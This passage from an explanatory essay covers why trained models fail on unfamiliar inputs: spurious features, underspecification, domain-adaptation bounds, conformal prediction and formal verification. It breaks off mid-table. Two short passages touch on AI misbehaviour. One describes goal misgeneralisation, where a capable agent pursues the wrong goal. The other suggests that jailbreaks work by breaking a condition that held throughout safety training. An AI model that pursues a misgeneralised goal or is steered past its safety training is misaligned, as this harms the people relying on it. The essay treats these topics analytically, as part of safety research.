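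The theorem averages over every possible labelling, and almost all of these have no pattern. In a typical one, two photographs of the same cat taken a tenth of a second apart would have unrelated labels. The actual world is not a random draw from that collection, as any good held-out score confirms. If the true labels were random, a classifier would get about half of 10,000 held-out photographs right, and the chance of it getting 99 per cent right would be negligible. The theorem implies that doing better than chance on yellow-pixel photographs takes an assumption the data did not supply. It gives no reason to expect 50 per cent errors on them, or to conclude that learning cannot work or that all methods are equally good in practice.

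Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience cannot supply the assumption. The same counting applies when each past problem is treated as one observation, so even if simple rules worked on the last hundred problems, the next can still be anything. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and it survives the day if it returns the number it receives. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those inputs correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new number. Natural selection can produce creatures that do better on new numbers only if the starting population already contains some functions more often than others. They suggest that this was the case in nature, because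 molecules form simple computing machinery more readily than complicated machinery.

### Where a network's bias comes from

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method produce one function rather than others that fit the training data equally well. In a neural network it has many sources, some of which developers choose carefully and others out of habit. One is the network's structure. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about cats on the left of the picture largely applies to cats on the right. Other sources are the random starting values of the parameters, the rule for adjusting them, the order of the examples and when the developers stop training.

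Some regularities in this bias are known. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI alignment, collects evidence that models learn the strongest patterns in their training data first. Networks simple enough to analyse mathematically first learn the directions in which inputs and outputs vary together most strongly. Small language models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and only later how to match nested brackets.

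Learning strong patterns first usually helps, but it becomes dangerous when the strongest pattern in the training data is not the one the developers wanted the model to learn.

### How a network learns a spurious feature

Image classifiers that should tell water birds from land birds often go by the water in the background. A toy classifier with two numbers as input shows how this can happen. The first number, s, describes the bird's shape and is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird. The second, b, describes the background and is +3 for water and −3 for land. It is larger because the background fills most of the picture and is easier to extract. The classifier computes

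score = (shape weight × s) +

and answers "water bird" if the score is positive. In the training photographs every water bird is on water and every land bird is on land.

1. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is high. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to how much that change would lower the loss. The background number is three times as large as the shape number, so the background weight grows three times as fast.
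2. After any number of steps, the background weight is therefore exactly three times the shape weight. If the shape weight is w, a water bird on water scores w + 9w, and nine tenths of that comes from the background.
3. As the scores grow, the loss approaches zero and the steps become tiny. No training photograph has a misleading background, so no step ever reduces the background's share.
4. In use, the classifier receives a photograph of a duck on a lawn. The score is w − 9w = −8w, and the answer is "land bird".

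After the first training step, the classifier would always score perfectly on held-out photographs from the same source. Longer training would make it more confident in its wrong answer about the duck on the lawn.

This also explains why the features to worry about are those that correlate with the right answer in the training data. A pixel that is red in every photograph does not help to tell cats from dogs, so training is unlikely to favour the swapping function. A watery background does help to tell the birds apart, so training may favour a function that relies on it.

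Adding a few photographs of ducks on lawns to the training data would change the outcome. Each would produce a high loss as long as the toy model gave more weight to the background than to the shape, and with enough training it would classify them correctly. A large network may instead memorise those few ducks, which lowers the training loss without reducing its reliance on water.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present a formula that shows how simplicity can win even when the data do count against it. It comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory and applies to Bayesian inference, which works out how probable each setting of the parameters is after n examples. Compare a simple solution, such as "go by the water", with a more accurate and more complex one. Leaving out smaller terms,

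log odds for the simple solution = (complexity gap × ln n) − (loss gap × n)

Suppose the simple solution has an average loss that is 0.001 higher and a complexity that is 10 lower. With 10,000 examples, its advantage from lower complexity is 92 and its disadvantage from higher loss is 10, so it ranks well above the accurate solution. The accurate solution ranks higher only above about 117,000 examples. If the training photographs contain no exceptions, the loss gap is zero, and more data of the same kind only increase the simple solution's advantage. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary training need not end at the settings that Bayesian inference ranks highest, so the formula helps explain the mechanism but does not predict what a particular network will learn.

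### Equal scores, different models

The best-known experiments on this problem come from Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, who first released their results in 2020. They trained the same kind of network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The resulting models had nearly identical scores on held-out data. The researchers then gave them stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' results differed much more on these tests, and the held-out scores did not predict which models would do well. The researchers named the problem underspecification and also found it in models for language processing and health records.

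The experiments showed that a developer who uses test scores to pick one of several equally good models leaves its behaviour on other inputs to chance. They did not show that every model fails under stress, and the networks they tested are old by now. Training with several seeds measures only part of the problem. The toy bird classifier would learn to rely on water from almost any small starting weights, so ten copies could all agree and still be wrong about the duck.

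In a more recent experiment, Aaronson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on data from Texas. They used a penalty on large weights to vary how many of the 711 available columns the model used. Each score is the average of the model's accuracy on higher earners and its accuracy on lower earners, averaged over five runs.

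| Columns used | Held-out score, California | Score, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns differ by a tenth of a percentage point in California, less than the variation between runs, and by more than nine points in Texas. Choosing the model with the best California score would have cost little here, because that model used about 450 columns and still scored 86.2 per cent in Texas. But nothing in the California scores warned against the 702-column version. (How far accuracy falls in real applications is a question for measurement, and the answers vary widely.)

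Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues go further and argue that two networks with equal performance on the training set can compute their answers in essentially different ways, so standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. Their paper reports no new experiment, but calls for research into the structure inside a network and how the training data shape it. By their own account, the link between internal structure and behaviour on new inputs still lacks a clear mathematical description, so for now developers cannot replace stress tests with inspection of a network's internal structure.

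Training data can also leave it ambiguous which goal a system is pursuing. A delivery robot might earn a reward for reaching the customer's door in a training town where every customer lives at the end of a street. Going to the door and going to the end of the street earn the same rewards there. In another town, the robot might drive skilfully past the right house. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable on the new inputs but pursues the wrong goal. The paper includes a lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce this result, but the lemma does not establish how often it happens.

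### Do simple functions solve the problem?

Optimists can accept the counting argument and still deny that it matters much in practice. They argue that neural networks strongly favour simple functions, and that this suits real data because real data have simple structure. There is considerable evidence that networks have this preference. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, an unusually large share of the possible parameter settings computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Other researchers have found that networks generalise well even when a random search, instead of the usual training procedure, finds parameters that fit the data, which suggests that the preference is partly built into networks themselves. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single class of models can do well on data from very different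 fields because the models and the data share this simplicity. On this view, the no-free-lunch theorem is true but does not describe the real world.

Aaronson and colleagues suggest one meaning of "simple", in which a simple function depends on few features. "Green" depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, while "grue" also depends on the date, so a learner that prefers simple functions will choose "green". They also prove that such functions carry over to changed inputs under certain conditions. The Texas results fit this idea, since the 102-column model lost less than one point and the 702-column model lost more than ten.

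Goodman's reply still applies. Counting features presupposes a list of features, and if the list contained "grue or bleen" instead of the kind of stone, the grue hypothesis would be the one that needed a single feature. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world has distinguished features, such as sight and sound. They extend their account to features that a network has mixed by weighted sums, but this does not exclude Goodman's swap, which is not a weighted sum.

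Ebtekar and colleagues explain the general difficulty using description length. A function is simple if it has a short description, but the length depends on the language. For any set of preferences among functions, somebody can devise a code that gives the preferred functions the shortest descriptions. They accept that Goldblum and colleagues are right about the match between models and data, but ask what the simplicity is relative to. The counting argument about past problems applies to the answer that this kind of simplicity has worked so far.

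This reply is weaker for engineers. They use a particular network on particular photographs and cannot switch languages at will, so whether the network's bias suits the task is a factual question, and often it does. The duck example is a more practical objection. "Water means water bird" is a simple rule about a real regularity, and for many networks it is simpler than any rule about bills and feet. A preference for simple functions can therefore make the mistake about the duck more likely, even though it rules out the red-pixel swap.

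### A faulty algorithm or the best available inference

When a classifier labels the duck on the lawn a land bird, either the algorithm missed the relevant information in the data or the data did not contain it. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a theoretical standard for telling these cases apart. They start from Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for combining the predictions of all possible computer programs. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the weight, and programs that predict badly lose weight as data arrive. The probability that the combination assigns to the actual data is at least any program's starting weight times the probability that program assigned to them. The combination's total loss is therefore at most 20 bits more than that of a program with starting weight 2⁻²⁰, no matter how much data arrives.

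Their new step deals with the choice of language. They let the programs consult everything already available to the person or system making the prediction, which they call an information vantage point. For an AI system, this might include software libraries, stored data and the web. They then prove that a rival can outperform this predictor by at most the amount of extra information the rival's code contains about the data, plus a fixed constant. No algorithm can create such information from nothing, so no realistic method does much better.

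In principle, this gives a test for the water birds. If the ideal predictor classifies the duck correctly from the same photographs and background information, a better general-purpose algorithm might do so too. If the ideal predictor makes the same mistake, the algorithm is not at fault, and the developers should work out what they know about ducks that is missing from the photographs and background information, and supply it.

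Nobody can run this test, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. The theorem also measures loss by the probability a predictor gave to what happened. It does not hold if loss is a count of wrong answers, which is often what safety engineers need. And it guarantees only that no realistic alternative would be much better than the ideal predictor, which could still be wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues think modern AI systems may roughly approximate the ideal predictor, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

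Developers can roughly check whether their data determine the intended rule by asking whether a careful person who had never heard of birds could work it out from the photographs and labels. If every water bird is photographed on water, that person could not tell whether "water bird" refers to the animal or the scene. Adding fifty photographs of ducks on lawns might resolve the ambiguity, but a better optimiser would not.

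The same difficulty arises when the training examples are meant to teach safety. Ebtekar and colleagues invent the word "saferous", meaning safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training, examples of safe responses are also examples of saferous ones. The researchers suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by making such a condition false. Developers can add training examples in which the condition is false, but only after they think of it or someone exploits it.

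## Guarantees under changed inputs and the assumptions they need

Some theorems guarantee that a model's error on inputs that differ from its training data will stay below a stated number, but only if the new data resemble the training data in a stated way. Raginsky and Recht's bound had this form, but nobody could calculate its dissimilarity term until the new answers were available. The value of any other bound to the developers of the camera component depends largely on whether they can check its condition before the cars reach the sixth city.

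### Overlap between training and use

Suppose the right label for each image stays the same and only the frequencies of the images change. Errors on a kind of image that was rare in the five cities hardly affected the test score, but they matter a great deal if that kind is common in the sixth city. Aaronson and colleagues limit the damage with a quantity called the weight ratio. Take every set of images E that has a probability of at least ε in use, and find the lowest value of

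Pr(E in training) / Pr(E in use)

A weight ratio of 1/50 at ε = 5 per cent means that any set of images making up at least 5 per cent of those seen in use is at most 50 times rarer in the training data.

If the component got at least 5 per cent of images wrong in use, those images would have a probability of at least 5/50 = 0.1 per cent in training. So if its error on the training distribution is below 0.1 per cent, its error in use is below 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the training error is that low, the developers would need to test the component on about 3,000 independent held-out images and find no mistakes. The component's actual test error is 1 per cent, so the same argument only shows that its error in use is at most 50 per cent.

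The bound on the error is lower when the shift is milder. In the example where the share of images with a pedestrian rose from 10 to 40 per cent, no set of images became more than four times as common, so the new error could be at most four times the old error of 0.65 per cent, or 2.6 per cent. The actual error was 1.1 per cent.

If the ratio is zero, there is no guarantee. Passengers stepping off trams in the middle of the road might appear in 5 per cent of the images from the sixth city and in none from the other five. The component could then get all of those images wrong and still have a perfect test score. Aaronson and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their theorem does not apply to most practical cases.

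The developers cannot establish the ratio from samples, because it covers every possible set of images. They can count night scenes, snow and trams in both places, and any of these counts can show that the ratio is low. They cannot confirm that it is high, however many counts they make, because a set they haven't checked might be missing from training. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) point out in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The component could also miss every wheelchair user and still have an error below 5 per cent.

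### How far the models can tell two places apart

The weight ratio covers differences that no model in the family could ever turn into an error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a measure that leaves these out. Their bound, without the allowance for sampling, is

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + d/2 + λ

The term d/2 is the largest gap, over all pairs of functions in the developers' family, between how often the two functions disagree in the five cities and how often they disagree in the sixth. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the error in the five cities and the error in the sixth that any single function in the family achieves. If the component's error on the training distribution is 1 per cent, d/2 is 4 percentage points and λ is 1.5 percentage points, its error in the sixth city is at most 6.5 per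 cent.

The proof is short. Let h be the component and h* the function that achieves λ.

1. Whenever h is wrong about an image in the sixth city, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the sixth city at most d/2 more often than in the five cities.
3. Whenever they disagree in the five cities, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there no more often than their two error rates added together.

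These add up to the component's error in the five cities, plus d/2, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors in both places.

This bound doesn't require the labelling rule to stay the same, and the developers can estimate d without labels. Roughly, they train a classifier of a suitable kind to tell which place an image came from. The more accurate the best such classifier is, the larger d is. Finding the best one is computationally intractable for most families of classifiers, so in practice people use a good one. This errs on the unsafe side by underestimating d, because a weaker classifier makes the two places look more alike than they are.

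For real shifts, d is often too large for the bound to be useful. In the red-pixel example, the plain and swapping functions disagree on every yellow-pixel photograph and on no training photograph, so d/2 is 100 per cent. Yet nobody expects a real classifier to fail on the yellow-pixel photographs. Aaronson and colleagues say that d is almost never small in the cases people care about.

The developers also cannot measure λ without labelled images from the sixth city. If they do label some, they can train on a mixture of the two errors, with a weight of α on the sixth city's error. The mixed error then differs from the sixth city's error by at most (1 − α) × (d/2 + λ). With the numbers above and α = 0.8, this bound is 1.1 percentage points. This weighting adds statistical noise, because most of the weight is now on a small number of images.

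### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Collecting images costs much less than labelling them, so the developers would like to adapt the component with labelled images from the five cities and unlabelled ones from the sixth. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three common assumptions to see which would guarantee success: similar inputs (a small d), a good joint function (a small λ), and covariate shift (an unchanged labelling rule).

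| Assumptions | Do they guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Similar inputs and a good joint function | Yes |
| Similar inputs and an unchanged labelling rule | No |
| A good joint function and an unchanged labelling rule | No |

Similar inputs and an unchanged rule do not guarantee correct labels. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the family contains only cut-off rules, which give one label below some number and the other label above it. The training inputs are the odd numbers, all labelled "clear", and the inputs in use are the even numbers. The share of training inputs in any stretch of the line is within 0.2 percentage points of the share of inputs in use, so d is tiny.

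Consider two possible worlds, one where all even numbers are labelled "clear" and one where they are all labelled "pedestrian". Within each world, every number has a single fixed label, so the labelling rule never changes. A learning algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, and whatever function it produces will mislabel in one world every even number it labels correctly in the other. The function's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100 per cent, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More data of the same kind would not help. A similar construction, in which the inputs in use are concentrated in a small part of the line, rules out the other failing pair.

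Real labels don't alternate like this, and the theorems concern the worst case, but they show how weak the covariate shift assumption is. It requires the same image to have the same label everywhere, but a camera hardly ever records the same image twice, so the assumption need not connect any image from the sixth city with any image from the other five. Developers rely on *similar* images having the same label, which is a further assumption and requires a measure of similarity.

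A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs in use. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can increase the error. Suppose inputs range from 0 to 100 and a rule must answer "pedestrian" below some cut-off and "clear" above it. The training labels are "pedestrian" up to 85, "clear" from 85 to 95 and "pedestrian" from 95 to 100. In use, all inputs lie above 95. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 85, because this gets only 5 per cent of the training inputs wrong. Giving more weight to the examples above 95 moves it to 100. This reduces the error in use from 100 per cent to 0 if the inputs are all pedestrians, but raises it from 0 to 100 per cent if they are all "clear". The developers see the same data in both cases. Interleaving the points as before produces the same result without changing the labelling rule.

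Other researchers train a network's inner layers to give images from both places the same distribution of internal features. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* that this too guarantees nothing by itself, and that it does harm when the labels have different frequencies in the two places. In the earlier label shift example, 10 per cent of images from the five cities contain a pedestrian, compared with 40 per cent from the sixth. If the features have the same distribution in both places, the component answers "pedestrian" equally often in both. With an error of 1 per cent in the five cities, it gives that answer for at most 11 per cent of images, so it must be wrong on at least 29 per cent of images in the sixth city. Without adaptation it was wrong on 1.1 per cent there.

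*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, by Ben-David and Urner, reports that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also describes cases in which nearly all of those samples can be unlabelled, which makes large samples easier to obtain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a few labels from the new setting might change the situation considerably.

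### A learner that can refuse

The impossibility theorems apply to algorithms that must always output a model. Klivans and colleagues instead let the algorithm reject the new data. It receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment examples, and either rejects the deployment examples or accepts them and outputs a function. If it accepts, the function must, with high probability, have low error in deployment. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm must accept with high probability, so it cannot simply reject everything. In the simplest version, the true rule must belong to a known family and be the same in training and deployment, but no assumption about the deployment inputs is needed.

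One of their methods checks how many new inputs fall where the rules that fit the training data could disagree. Suppose the true rule is a cut-off on a single number, and the training data place it between 40 and 42. Every cut-off in that range gives the same answer for inputs outside it, so those answers are certain. The developers then count how many unlabelled inputs from the sixth city fall inside the range. If 30 out of 10,000 do, the error in use is at most about 0.3 per cent, give or take sampling error. If half do, the algorithm rejects.

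Of the conditions in this section, this comes closest to one that people can check before deployment, and it is much more useful than a bare assumption. So far it works efficiently for simple families, such as decision trees or rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal distribution. For some other families, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs time exponential in the number of dimensions, even though ordinary learning is considerably faster. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks with one hidden layer, which are still far simpler than a camera network with dozens of layers. When no function in the family is perfect, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this,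 so the guarantee still needs an assumption about the new labels.

### Matching only the features that matter

The sixth city may differ from the others in thousands of ways that have nothing to do with pedestrians. Aaronson and colleagues' main theorem gives a guarantee that holds despite such differences. Suppose the right answer depends on at most k of the n input features, and the developers consider only models that use at most k features. Given enough training examples, with high probability every such model that fits all of them has low error wherever the features that the right answer depends on and those the model uses together have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features can change in any way.

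The number of examples needed grows with k × log n, so adding irrelevant features costs little. If the match is only approximate, the weight ratio r on the relevant features takes the place of equality. A further version allows for labels that no function fits perfectly and bounds the error in use by

(lowest achievable training error + λ) / r + ε

where ε is a margin that shrinks with more data. If the lowest achievable training error is 1 per cent, λ is 2 per cent and r is 1/2, the bound is 6 per cent plus the margin.

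For a guarantee to hold, a new input must match the training data in both the features that determine the correct output and the features the model uses, because the model may have learned to rely on an irrelevant feature that stayed constant in training. Two models that fit the same data can therefore be safe on different inputs.

The condition concerns combinations of features, which are harder to check than single features. The bird classifier in the toy example takes shape and background as inputs but relies on the background. Suppose that in use, as before, half the birds are water birds and half the backgrounds show water, but the background is no longer related to the kind of bird. Each feature has the same frequencies as before, but the classifier is now wrong half the time because the pairing has changed.

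Aaronson and colleagues had the same difficulty with their census data. For each column, they measured how much its distribution differed between California and Texas. The largest difference among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns, and accuracy in Texas began to fall at the same point. They present this as an illustration, not a check of the theorem's condition, because they measured the columns one at a time and do not know which features income depends on. The condition is harder still for a camera, because a large network usually depends at least slightly on every pixel, so "the features the model uses" may mean the whole image.

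### Learning from several places at once

Developers can use the differences between the five cities to find out which features to distrust. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for this purpose in 2019. The method searches for internal features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment.

Suppose 95 per cent of the water birds in one collection of photographs are on water, and 70 per cent in another. A classifier that uses the background should give it more weight in the first collection than in the second, so no single weight is best for both. The bird's shape has the same relation to the answer in both collections, so the method keeps shape and drops the background.

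This only works if the unreliable features vary between the training environments. All five cities had dry weather, so a feature that depends on dry roads would look invariant. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that even in a simple linear model, the method can fail unless there are more environments than unreliable features. Developers can check that a relation holds in the places where they have labels, but they have to assume it will hold in the next place. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that, on a range of image datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as methods designed for new environments.

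Distributionally robust optimisation takes a more cautious approach. As Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, define it, the developers choose a set U of distributions and then look for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in U:

minimise over models h: the largest expected loss of h under any distribution in U

In one version, U contains every mixture of the five cities. The error rate on a mixture is a weighted average of the five cities' error rates, so a component that gets at most 2 per cent wrong in the worst city gets at most 2 per cent wrong on any mixture. This covers changes in how much driving takes place in each city, but not a sixth city with snow, because that city is not a mixture of the five. In another version, U contains all distributions within a certain distance of the training data, and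 the developers have to choose the distance. A short distance may leave out the sixth city, while a long one can make the component do worse on ordinary cases because its training must also account for absurd ones.

Li and colleagues try to learn U from the data. Their guarantee assumes that the known places and the new one are independent random draws from a single population of places. This is the i.i.d. assumption applied to places instead of images, so the sample size is the number of known places. They also assume that all the distributions share the same range of possible inputs. They tested the method on stocking shops and choosing investments, not on recognising images.

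Testing in five cities supports only a weak guarantee. If a fixed component is tested in five cities that played no part in its training, and a sixth is drawn from the same population, each of the six is equally likely to be the one where it performs worst. The chance that it performs worse in the new city than in all those tested is therefore one in six. The developers would need 19 test cities to reduce that chance to one in twenty.

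### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, relies on the same counting argument. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, here 99 per cent.

1. The developers take 999 labelled images that they did not use in training. For each one they calculate a score that is high when the model found the true label implausible, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to it.
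2. They sort the scores and note the 990th smallest.
3. For a new image, they calculate the score of each possible label and output every label whose score is no higher than that value.

The set leaves out the right label only if the new image's score is among the ten highest of the thousand. If the new image is equally likely to take any place in the order, the chance that the set leaves out the right label is at most 1 per cent. When the set contains both "pedestrian" and "clear", the car can slow down.

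The method works with any model, although a bad one will give many sets that contain every label. It requires the 999 images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, but images from the sixth city violate it if their scores tend to be higher than those of the 999. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a version for covariate shift in 2019. That version requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of image has become, which raises the overlap problem again.

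Even when the condition holds, the 99 per cent guarantee is an average over all images. If night scenes make up 2 per cent of images, the method could leave out the right label in half of them and still meet the guarantee. Developers can test the method separately on each group they have thought of, provided they have enough labelled images of it.

### Proofs about a network

These guarantees are all statistical, whereas formal verification proves that a trained network has some property for every input in a region, without assuming anything about how often each input occurs. The usual property is local robustness, which for a given image means that the network's answer stays the same whenever each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. The images within that limit form a small "ball" around the original.

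A simple method calculates a range for each quantity in the network from the ranges of its inputs. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is positive for every input in those ranges. Testing could not show this, because there are infinitely many such inputs. But the calculated ranges become too wide as they pass through the layers. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, the method puts a − a between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. More exact methods split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active, but 50 neurons that could be either active or inactive can give 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion.

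Size has therefore always been the main obstacle. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues described verifiers as limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of input dimensions that could change. They doubted that traditional methods would scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons, since these methods already struggled with ordinary programs of a few thousand lines. Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported such a network, which sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. With pixel changes of up to 3 per cent of the brightness range, they could prove a correct and stable answer for only about 35 per cent of the test photographs.

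Faster verifiers would extend these limits, but local robustness would still not be a guarantee about pedestrians. The toy bird classifier gave the duck on the lawn a score of −8w, which means "land bird". If the shape and background numbers can each change by up to 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.4w and remains negative. This is a complete formal proof that the classifier is robust around this photograph, but the classifier gives the wrong answer for every input in that range.

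New images are also far from the old ones, pixel by pixel, so an image from the sixth city will lie outside every ball the developers have checked. To prove that the component recognises pedestrians, they would need a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. If they had such a definition, they could have programmed it instead of training the component on examples.

Proofs are more informative when people can write the requirement in terms of the inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and received five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, so the researchers could state what a network should advise for a range of distances and speeds and prove that it did so. The proof still assumed that the sensors reported those numbers correctly.

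### Is provable safety a sensible aim?

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

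For the car, the model of the world would have to cover braking on snow, how people move, and what pattern of pixels a person in a hood produces. Physics helps a great deal with the braking but much less with the pixels, and a learned model of how images arise would raise the same questions about unfamiliar inputs as the component does. Supporters can answer that an explicit model can at least be criticised and tested, and that it can include its own uncertainty. This is an advantage over a network whose assumptions nobody can list, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough model of a city street.

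In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. By "assurance" they mean a justified bound on failures, such as one failure per million demands. Engineers of conventional critical systems support such claims with tests and a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a network's internal workings by experiment and cannot inspect them in detail. They welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable, but deny that it amounts to assurance.

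They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. For example, a conventional program could brake whenever radar detects an object within stopping distance, regardless of the camera component's output. Engineers could prove that this program works as intended without knowing how the network reacts to sledges.

Bensalem and colleagues take a position between these two. They agree that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for learned components, and observe that failures are too easy to find to hope for a perfect component. But they think provable *statistical* guarantees are achievable. These would cover the risk in use, which is the probability that the model is wrong about a random input.

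They want to bound this risk for each component and work out how to combine these bounds into one for the whole vehicle. Because verification before deployment may be insufficient, they also want engineers to observe the system in operation and estimate its reliability from the recorded data. A monitor that hands over unfamiliar inputs is useful here, since the guarantee then has to cover only the model and monitor together. Their 2023 paper is a proposal, however, and does not demonstrate such a guarantee for a real vehicle. Any such bound would also depend on how often each input occurs in use, which can change.

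Of the three positions, Bloomfield and Rushby's requires the least of the learned component, and it seems clearly right for the braking program. Its weak point is perception. A guard that brakes for every radar echo will also brake for metal signs and drain covers, and a guard that can tell these from a child may itself need machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem for self-driving cars, and accept that where a guard has to recognise other road users, engineers must also make the learned parts as reliable as they can.

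## How trained models have performed on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers cannot always avoid learned components, even when they want to trust them as little as possible, so they need to know how much accuracy those components lose on inputs unlike their training data. No theorem gives the size of this loss for a real network, but researchers have measured it for many kinds of distribution shift. The losses range from a few percentage points to most of a model's accuracy.

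### Collecting the same test set again

The mildest experiment of this kind tests models on new images of the same sort as those in the original test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept as close to the original source as they could (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). A broad range of networks lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on it. The same group did this for the much larger ImageNet collection in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

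The newest models lost the least accuracy, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If the losses had come from developers spending years choosing models by their scores on the same test images, the newest models should have lost the most. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, a small covariate shift, and that accuracy depends heavily on details of how people select and clean the data.

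Logan Engstrom and colleagues re-examined the ImageNet result in 2020 and found that much of the drop came from how the replication team had selected its images. The team had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who agreed with the label. This share is a noisy measure when each image has few annotators, and the noise led the team to choose harder images than it intended. After a correction for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so the original figure overstates how badly the networks generalised. The episode still gives developers reason for concern, because a careful team trying to reproduce a data source ended up with a noticeably different one.

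Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS in 2021 to test models under shifts that occur in real applications. Its ten datasets include wildlife photographs from cameras at new sites and satellite images from later years. For another of the datasets, a network is trained to find tumours in slides of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals. Its accuracy was about 93 per cent on held-out slides from those hospitals and about 70 per cent on slides from another hospital. About half the samples in each group show tumours, so label shift cannot explain the drop. The hospitals stain and scan their tissue differently, which is a covariate shift. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied by several percentage points between training runs.

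### Models that do better on familiar data

A developer choosing between models may care less about the size of the drop than about whether the best model on familiar data is also the best elsewhere. John Miller and colleagues studied this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), using many models and several kinds of shift. On most of the shifts, accuracy on new data rose steadily with accuracy on familiar data, and the relation was close enough to predict a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data. On the tumour slides, the relation was weak.

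This trend can be consistent with the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, in which held-out scores did not predict which networks would do well in stress tests. Those networks had nearly identical held-out scores, while Miller's ranged from poor to excellent. A strong trend over the whole range can coexist with a lot of scatter among the few models at the top, which are the ones a developer would choose between. The trend also concerns only how models rank, so the best model on a new hospital's slides may still do much worse there than on slides from the hospitals it was trained on.

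More recent work suggests that the trend can be misleading. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues searched the standard shifted test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar inputs did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, sometimes making up more than half of the shifted test set.

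An average can hide this. Suppose 1,000 x-rays come from a new hospital, and on 200 of them a marker that used to go with the disease now goes with its absence.

| | 800 ordinary x-rays | 200 with the marker reversed | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% right | 60% right | 76% right |
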